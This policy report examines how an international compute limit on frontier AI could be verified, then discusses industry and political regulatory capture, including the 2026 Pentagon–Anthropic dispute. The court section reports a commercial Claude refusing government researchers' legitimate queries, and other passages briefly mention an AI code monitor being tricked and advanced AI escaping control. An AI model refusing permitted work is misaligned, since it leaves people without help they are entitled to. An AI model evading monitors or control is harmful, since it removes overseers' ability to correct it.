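*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million unexplained. Finding the data centres that house the chips is harder. Epoch's search, which covered only large data centres, located 15% of the chips. Smuggled chips would also be missing from any register.

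Companies that rent out chips also keep billing records, which show what hardware each customer used and for how long. A regulator could make these companies confirm who their customers are, as banks must, and report anyone whose total use came close to a limit. The companies would not have to read customers' data or code. But a customer can spread its work over several providers and countries, and a developer with its own data centre has no provider to report it.

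### Satellites and electricity records

Satellites can search for undeclared sites without the other country's permission. A data centre with 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on such a small building. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

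Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre uses power steadily day and night, unlike most offices, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners. Below about 100 kilowatts, a site cannot be told apart from millions of ordinary commercial customers. Ansari adds that nobody has published the rate of false alarms for this method. But Gan's estimate of how long cooperation can last assumes there are no false alarms.

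Satellite images reveal little private information. Electricity records reveal more, because inspectors must examine the electricity use of many businesses unrelated to AI. Neither method is reliable against a determined government. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although the larger sites would be difficult to hide.

### Site inspections

At a declared data centre, inspectors can check a random sample of chips against the register and install cameras to make sure none are removed between visits. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this almost immediately. These inspections require letting foreigners into valuable and sometimes secret buildings. The START treaties are a precedent. Under them, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, as Barnett (2026)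 notes in *The Closing Window*.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check what chips are computing, which counting them does not show. The operator logs every job, and inspectors rerun some of the jobs to see whether they produce the recorded results. If the verified jobs account for nearly all the available chip time, too little remains for a forbidden training run.

The accounts can leave out very little chip time. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum. If inspectors verify 99% of the chip time, the other 1% still allows about 10²³ operations a month, which would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ in ten months.

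Rerunning a job also requires its code and data, which may be among a developer's most valuable secrets. The two sides would need a data centre that both trusted not to leak them, and no such facility exists yet. Restricting the cables between chips would reveal less, because inspectors would need access to the building but not to the code. They could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only slow connections to the outside. Developers could still use the chips to answer users' questions, but could not efficiently combine them with others for a larger training run.

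If neither side trusted any of these checks, both could switch the chips off and have inspectors confirm it. People would then be unable to use existing AI systems as well.

### Devices on or near the chips

Chips could report some information automatically. Servers around the world can check a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies, since the delay limits how far away the chip can be. The chip signs each reply with a secret key. Anyone who extracts the key can make another computer reply in the chip's place, so the chip needs strong protection against tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimate that new chips with good enough security are at least two years away. A separate security processor, sealed in a case with an existing chip, might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

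A meter on the chip could count its operations. H100s already have counters, but these are designed for finding faults, and an operator could tamper with them. Secure meters are the devices a treaty needs most, but they are also the least developed. Ansari reports estimates of 18 months to four years to develop them, and four more years before enough chips have them.

Software can also guess what a chip is doing from its power use and network traffic. Such programs have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only among users who were not trying to hide it.

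How much privacy a compliance check leaves depends on its design. A location device may reveal only roughly where a chip is, whereas a device that inspects the chip's memory could expose a company's model or its users' conversations. If chips need a regularly renewed licence to run, whoever issues the licences can switch off the chips by withholding renewal. Some designs would divide this power among several parties.

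### Interviews and whistleblowers

Someone who works on a secret project can reveal it, however small its data centre. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to work for a wide range of agreements, and governments could introduce them without new technology. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, most existing rules for frontier AI already protect whistleblowers.

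A treaty could also reward whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by the draft treaty's lead author, suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Asylum would matter most in countries where exposing a state secret can mean prison.

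Interviews reach people who would not come forward themselves. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent mistreatment, but the researcher could then be less willing to answer honestly about a government project. He includes lie detectors as an extra check, although scientists have not shown that they are reliable. He argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. But an innocent researcher who failed the test would then become a suspect.

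These methods expose people's work, contacts and loyalties, and they are least likely to find a small project whose staff believe in it.

### Monitoring research

Research restrictions are meant to stop better training methods from undermining a compute limit, but chip inspections would miss much of this research. Scher cites a study of two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers could have produced about half of the new methods behind them with fewer than eight H100s. The draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities.

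Two facts make compliance easier to check. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Only a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so inspectors could concentrate on them.

Scher considers three kinds of violator: a secret government project, a known AI company, and academics with few resources. His 28 measures fall into four groups.

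Measures against secret projects come closest to ordinary spying and policing. Besides whistleblowers and interviews, they include watching researchers' communications, tracing payments for chips or staff, searching homes and computers, and sting operations in which agents pretend to recruit for an illegal project. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve the searches. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by allowing short-notice inspections that a country cannot refuse, but no country has ever requested one.

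Known AI companies would accept checks on their daily work. Researchers would submit their plans before starting and their results before publishing. An AI system would read the company's code and alert inspectors to suspected violations without showing them the rest. Full-time auditors could work on site, much like the embedded evaluators Amodei proposes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Stricter versions would put monitoring software on work computers or confine researchers to secure rooms without their phones. These measures would reveal nearly everything employees do at work, but not what they do elsewhere. The AI system that reads the code might also make mistakes or be tricked.

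A third group of checks covers how declared chips are used. Inspectors could review the code of every large training run for unfamiliar methods, so that a secret project could not use its discoveries on a monitored cluster. This is one of the measures Scher values most. Other checks would extend to the public, with software scanning the questions users ask AI and the answers they get to catch people using it for forbidden research. AI companies already scan for misuse, but they would have to prove to outside inspectors that they were scanning everything. A stricter rule would let chips run only approved models.

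The last group is meant to keep the means of doing research from spreading. Companies would protect their training methods, data and model weights against theft. They might also have to build models that are bad at AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of the training data. Such a rule would probably make the models worse at programming, one of their most useful skills.

Scher still considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and automated research would make it worse. A hidden project that needs human experts has to recruit them, and any of them might reveal it. If AI systems can do the research, the project needs little more than chips and a copy of a capable model.

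A ban would reduce frontier research even without perfect enforcement, because most people and investors avoid serious crimes. Scher guesses that effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. But he leaves open which research governments should forbid, and until someone defines that, inspectors would have wide discretion over whom to investigate. Software that shows an inspector who is working on training methods can also show who is talking to a journalist. Scher warns that officials could misuse some of the measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

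### How falling compute requirements widen the search

Without effective restrictions on research, a compute limit would have to keep falling. Suppose a limit of 10²⁶ operations is just low enough to prevent developers from building a certain dangerous system. If the compute needed to build that system falls threefold a year, the limit has to drop by a factor of 81 in four years, to about 1.2 × 10²⁴.

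The table shows how many H100s could reach the limit in 100 days, at the same speed as in the inspection example:

| Years | Limit if the need falls threefold a year | H100s needed | Limit if it falls tenfold a year | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 10²⁵ | 2,900 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 10²⁴ | 290 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 10²³ | 29 |
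| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 10²² | 3 |

Satellites reliably find sites with more than about 10,000 chips. A violator could stay below that size after about a year at the threefold rate, and after less than six months at the tenfold rate.

Algorithmic progress is probably faster than threefold a year. That figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and counts only pre-training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) includes post-training and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, estimates about twentyfold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a lower estimate of 3.5-fold from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

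After four years, the limit would have to be about 6 × 10²⁴ at a twofold rate, but at a fiftyfold rate it would have to be so low that a single H100 could reach it in half a day.

A compute limit might slow the fall. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains it estimates to two changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. If a treaty kept all runs small, developers would gain less from such changes. Part of the measured progress also comes from distillation, and developers could not distil a dangerous system that did not yet exist. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers under a lasting limit might find methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories do now. Nobody has observed the rate under such a limit, so the tenfold estimate may be too high under a treaty.

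A lower limit covers more organisations. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, from 12 developers. Only two of the models with a numerical estimate were above 10²⁶, one from xAI and one from Anthropic. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³. Interpolating between these counts gives about 90 models above 1.2 × 10²⁴. If the average number of models per developer is about the same as it is above 10²⁵, those 90 models come from roughly three dozen developers.

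This is a rough figure for 2025, and the number is growing. Epoch expected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The same growth puts pressure on the EU to raise its threshold of 10²⁵, above which developers have extra duties. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments wanted an update because tens of models would soon pass the threshold. Regulators can raise the threshold for a disclosure rule as the frontier advances, but they have to lower a limit meant to block a particular capability, which moves it towards universities and small companies.

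Inspectors would also have to consider everyone who could break the limit in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough to power 100 H100s. Most contain few or no AI chips, but an inspector may have to look inside to find out.

Violators could also divide a training run among small clusters connected over the internet. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or having internet providers look for suspicious data transfers. Under the second measure, providers would also search other people's network traffic.

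Training limits also miss developers who stay below the limit but make a model more capable by letting it work longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing compute thresholds counts the computing used this way. Covering it would mean monitoring models after training, which is much harder because a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The owner of a dangerous model also cannot prove to another country that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore argues for stopping such models before anyone trains them.

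If an ordinary graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous system, limits on compute would no longer work. Governments would then have to either tolerate the risk or consider mass surveillance of the kind the philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed.

### How long will the chip supply stay narrow?

Supporters of chip controls reply that all this is still far off, because few organisations make or own the relevant hardware. At the end of 2025, five large American cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and three companies make the fast memory these chips need. Inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored building.

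This is a good answer for new chips, but it does not help find chips already sold. If a million chips are unaccounted for and each is about as powerful as an H100, they could support about 35 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10²⁶ operations each, or about 2,800 runs of 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations each.

The manufacturing bottleneck should last for some years. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today. But as the limit falls, simpler chips become good enough, and more manufacturers can make them. Even then, a secret factory would be easier to find than a secret data centre.

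The devices may arrive too late to make full use of the bottleneck. On Ansari's figures, secure meters would be widespread five and a half to eight years after serious work on them began. Even at the slow, threefold rate, a limit that started at 10²⁶ would be within reach of 70 chips after five and a half years and 4 chips after eight. Restrictions on research could slow this down, but enforcing them would require monitoring people.

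Barnett recommends that governments start tracking chips now, put location devices in new ones, and encourage small users to rent compute instead of buying it. These steps would mostly burden chipmakers and cloud companies. If governments wait until a few hundred chips are enough to build frontier AI, they will have to search many more businesses and rely more heavily on monitoring researchers.

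## Regulatory capture by the industry

Industry capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. AI companies have a great deal of money at stake in what legislators require of frontier AI and in how strictly officials apply the law. They may weaken rules that would have restrained them, or obtain rules that keep competitors out.

### Stigler's theory

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves, and that it works mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though the idea is now closely linked with his name.

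An industry could ask the government for cash, but new companies would soon arrive to claim a share. Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over who may enter its market. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if they served only one railway station, but just 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railways.

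Voters put up with such rules because the costs are spread across the public while the gains go to a small group. Oil import quotas cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in Stigler's time, or about $25 a person. Few people would notice such a loss, let alone campaign against it, but the oil companies had a strong incentive to defend the quotas. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones. An organised industry can reward politicians with votes, campaign money or a job after they leave office.

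Regulators also depend on companies for information. Governments currently rely on developers' own compute figures, and CAISI has too little money to match the companies' own testing. Officials who hope to work in the industry later have another reason not to anger it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) mentions a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in several industry-friendly decisions and left about a year later for a senior job at a regulated company.

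Finally, a company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its rivals more. A $10 million audit takes 0.1% of annual revenue from a company with $10 billion in sales, but 20% from a start-up with $50 million. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two real cases from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can afford the required tests much more easily than small ones can, and the American banking reforms of 2010 drove many small banks out of business. Both sets of rules may still have made the public safer.

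### What counts as proof

Stigler thought that economists should work out the purpose of a law from who gains by it. Carpenter and Moss consider this far too easy, because every regulation benefits somebody. They ask for three things before anyone concludes that an industry has captured a regulation:

1. An account of the public interest, clear enough that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong.
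2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

A motive alone does not prove capture. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the railways could make good use of the commission. Scholars have often quoted his letter as evidence of capture, but it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected. Carpenter and Moss find the third point hard to prove even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, perhaps the best-documented American case.

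They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished or completely replaced the regulation. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits, but the regulation still does more good than harm. An AI law could therefore favour the largest developers and still be worth having.

### The charge against Anthropic and OpenAI

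Within days of Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, replied that Anthropic and OpenAI led the field and could simply slow down. He said that if they insisted on their preferred rules first, he would regard the proposal as "just another bid for regulatory capture" (quoted in Townhall, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026).

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) sets out the argument most fully:

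1. Audits are a fixed cost, which a large company can absorb and a start-up cannot.
2. If a federal approval process depended on model size, Anthropic could satisfy it and start-ups could not.
3. The agency's advisers and the evaluators would come from non-profits that Anthropic's investors fund.
4. The main loser would be Meta, whose open models Anthropic and OpenAI can neither buy nor outspend.

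The article also suggests a motive. Anthropic lost between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 to 2025, while Meta made a profit of more than $60 billion in a single year.

The charge of capture is unproven by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The two sides disagree about what is in the public interest. If advanced AI could escape control and kill large numbers of people, audits may serve the public even when they hurt start-ups. The Blaze (2026) argues that developers can fix the failures behind recent incidents with better sandboxes and monitoring. If so, a compulsory slowdown might protect established companies and achieve little else.

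Congress has not passed the rules in question, so no policy has shifted yet. The critics mostly infer intent from who would benefit, but some of Amodei's positions fit poorly with a plan to shut out competitors. Townhall complained that his September essay did not mention product liability, but in November he asked Congress to preserve liability in full and to let states pass stricter laws.

The critics have a stronger case about the evaluators. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but according to *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* in The American Conservative, it gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The article also says that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

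Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for legislators, proposes that evaluators have no financial interest in the developer and disclose their funding. It also suggests that a common fund could pay them and that an agency could assign them to companies at random. It is hard to see how a firm with a billion-dollar contract from a developer could meet the standard on financial interest when evaluating that developer.

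### Who would the rules cover in three years?

Amodei answers the charge by saying that the rules would cover only the largest companies. Lawfare explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act protect smaller developers through a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups dispute that this is enough. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and that either earn $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

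Stigler's theory allows for such exemptions. He observed that small companies have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received a quota equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day, while the largest received 3.8%.

The compute threshold will soon exclude few serious developers, because Epoch AI expects many models to pass even ten times that amount by the start of 2030. By late 2029, the financial thresholds would therefore mostly determine which developers are excluded. Anthropic would adjust the revenue threshold for inflation, but AI companies can grow much faster than prices. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would pass $500 million in three years if its revenue tripled every year. A company trying to catch the leaders might pass the research threshold even sooner, because frontier training is expensive.

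The law would then cover most of the companies capable of challenging today's leaders. Small companies would remain exempt only as long as they did not build frontier models. An agency would review the criteria every year with advice from the industry and others, which would give large companies a regular chance to influence them.

A law's requirements determine whether it would keep a challenger out. Reports and audits that cost $20 million a year would take 2% of a billion-dollar research budget, which is unlikely to stop anyone. Capability thresholds could be a bigger obstacle, because a newcomer would need advanced security and safety measures before training a model, and the leaders already have at least some of these.

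A waiting period might help challengers instead. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own 14-day version applies to models that advance the state of the art. A law written this way would delay the leader and let followers catch up. If the law compared each model with the same company's previous one, a challenger making large jumps would have to wait too.

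Anthropic's criteria do not exempt open-weight models, and some of the proposed duties hardly make sense for them. Developers would have to protect their weights from theft, and in extreme cases an agency could make them restrict access to a model already in use. Neither is possible once the weights are public. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, so an honest assessor would often rate it as more dangerous than a closed model with the same abilities. A regulator might then approve the closed model and block the open one.

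Such a decision could be right if the model would help people make biological weapons. It would still benefit companies that sell closed models and hurt exempt start-ups that build products on open ones. American incumbents would benefit less as long as Americans could download Chinese models. So the reply works for small companies that use AI or train modest models, but much less well for open-weight developers at the frontier.

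### Capture that weakens the rules

Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which companies get rules weakened or persuade officials not to enforce them. They think most of the recent alarm about capture concerns this form. Federal preemption is one possible way to weaken rules. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. The FRONTIER Act would similarly override state rules on frontier AI, but it would also replace them.

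Companies can also use safety technology for this purpose. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) builds on a 2003 study of file-sharing networks by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who distinguished avoiding a law from changing it.

Encryption can help a company avoid privacy law, which mainly covers data that identify a person. In 2018 Google and Mastercard combined encrypted data to find out whether people who saw an advertisement online later bought the product in a shop. Google argued that neither company could see the other's identifiable data. In 2021 Google told the EU that some privacy technologies, including federated learning, which trains a model on users' own devices, would make it hard to give regulators direct access to training data.

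Companies can influence what the law says. Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final Act exempts much of it. Such exemptions give companies a reason to call their models "open source" even when experts dispute the label, as some experts did with Meta's Llama models.

Evaluations can help delay binding rules. Developers describe their tests as rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards, which makes voluntary commitments look sufficient. They also describe the science of testing as too young to support strict laws. In a 2024 letter on California's SB 1047 bill, Amodei called this immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Anthropic still describes the field as young in its 2026 framework, but now proposes compulsory testing.

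Yew and Judge show that companies benefit from these technologies and cite them when lobbying. They do not argue that the technologies fail to protect people, or establish that the lobbying changed the law. The open-source exemption comes closest to showing such influence, since Google asked for it and the EU granted it, but lawmakers may have had other reasons.

Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a study published in 2024, before the disputes of 2026. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. In 15 of the interviews, they named agenda-setting (shaping which issues policymakers discuss) as a channel for this influence. The study records what experts expected and observed, so it cannot show how much the companies changed policy.

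### Lobbying and campaign money

The number of companies lobbying on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, according to Yew and Judge. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors also gave more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups before the 2026 midterms. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and dark money groups do not disclose their donors.

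Two networks with opposing aims dominated the spending. The totals below come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* and the details of the donors largely from Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026):

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Raised by late September 2026** | $125 million | $80 million |
| **Main donors** | The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave half |
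| **Aim** | A single national approach with lighter rules | Stricter government oversight |

Leading the Future's affiliate, Build American AI, opposes state regulation and wants Congress to override it, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. Andreessen Horowitz presents its position as a defence of start-ups. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), written for the firm, warns that without start-ups, large companies will control the market. It also supports a national transparency standard. The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it too has a financial interest in the rules it recommends.

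The Los Angeles Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state elections (*Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*).

Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the spending figures from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill as a New York legislator and who lost in June. Only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

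These figures are good evidence that the industry is trying to influence policy, but weaker evidence that it is succeeding. Bores said the spending drew attention to AI as an issue. After the November elections, Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that groups favouring safety rules had done well. The split within the industry should also make capture harder, since Stigler expected organised opponents to delay or prevent the rules an industry wanted.

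### How each form would affect a slowdown

Rules that kept competitors out would leave the leading developers racing one another. This could reduce the danger, since races with fewer teams are usually safer in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. The capture would then be what Carpenter and Moss call weak, because the public would still be better off than with no regulation. But the remaining companies would be harder to displace, and any slowdown would depend on their cooperation. An agency that relied on their information and former staff would struggle to enforce a limit they no longer wanted.

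Corrosive capture can let the race continue even if the law survives. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a fine of 2 was enough to stop the race. If lobbying reduces the fine to 0.5, racing alone still brings 3.5, more than the 3 from mutual restraint. Both developers then race and get 0.5 each after paying the fine.

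## Regulation as a tool of political control

Political capture occurs when officials use regulatory powers to reward allies, punish critics or control society. The regulator then serves the people in office, possibly at the expense of the companies it supervises, whereas under industry capture it serves those companies. The same law can lead to either, because officials with the power to block AI models could use it to protect a company from its rivals or to punish their own critics.

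### What counts as political capture

Officials who sincerely want to reduce a danger may still write rules that are too strict or too broad. This is honest overreach, which differs from political capture. An agency that delayed every new model for a year out of excessive caution would be overreaching, but it would be political capture if the agency delayed only the models of companies that had criticised the president.

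Nationalisation differs from political capture because the state takes over the ownership or management of a company, as the US government did with the country's railways during the First World War. A government could use a nationalised AI company for political ends, but the takeover would be visible and the government would have to answer for the results. Political capture is harder to see because it leaves companies in private hands and works through permits, contracts and threats.

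Carpenter and Moss's test for industry capture can be adapted to political capture. Anyone who alleges it should identify the public purpose of a power, then show that officials used the power for something else and did so for political reasons. Motive is the hardest part to prove. It helps to ask whether the officials would have treated a friendlier company the same way. American courts use a similar test when a critic sues the government for retaliation. Once the critic shows that their speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, the government has to show that it would have punished them anyway.

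### The two uses Anthropic refused

In 2026 two federal courts considered whether the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California laid out the undisputed facts that August in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

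That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for how much surveillance AI makes possible. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the restrictions, because it could not see how the military used Claude, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

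On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had other suppliers and that they would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might invoke the 1950 Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

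Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and announced the designation. He also barred every company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

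The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two statutes. The next day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close". More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and the company told the court it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

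### The conflicting rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, one for each statute. On 26 March, Lin suspended the measures before her while the case continued. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

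The final rulings also conflicted:

| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Statute** | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| **Who can pose the risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Is hostile intent necessary?** | Yes | No |
| **Why officials acted** | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
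| **Failure to give advance notice** | Violated Anthropic's rights | Harmless error |
| **Result** | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found little support for the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic was a security risk. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The same restrictions had applied for two years without the Pentagon raising any supply chain risk. Officials also kept negotiating with the company they were treating as a potential saboteur, and in April discussed working with it on its Mythos model. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

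The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. Lin had given such evidence much less weight. The refusals came from a commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to the operation that officials cited in her case.

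Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit because she thought FASCSA, too, required malicious intent. Republican presidents appointed both her and Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, so party loyalty alone does not explain the split.

The D.C. Circuit's reading could affect other developers. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that under this ruling, ordinary training, safety guardrails and contract restrictions can count as "manipulation" if they might prevent the government from using a product as it wants. A supplier may therefore lose defence work because of safeguards that a safety regulator would want it to have.

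Still, the surviving ban is much narrower than the boycott Hegseth announced. A defence contractor cannot use Claude on contracts the order covers, but it can generally use it in the rest of its business.

### The Pentagon's position since the rulings

In early September, after losing before Lin, Michael repeated that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. He said so again on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic went public at a value of almost $2 trillion. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that the company would not allow Claude to be used for weapons development or managing battles. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two in the court record. Yet the Pentagon had used Anthropic's models to support operations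 in the war with Iran, even after the negotiations collapsed.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November.

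The government is also using supply chain powers against foreign suppliers, their original target. In early December, *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) described new federal restrictions on the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a sign that these powers are becoming more important.

### Punishment without an AI regulator

The Pentagon was entitled to stop buying Claude, as Lin said. An army has good reason not to depend on a supplier that might object to an operation. The case for calling this political capture is that officials also tried to cut Anthropic off from companies doing unrelated work, a day after its chief executive criticised them.

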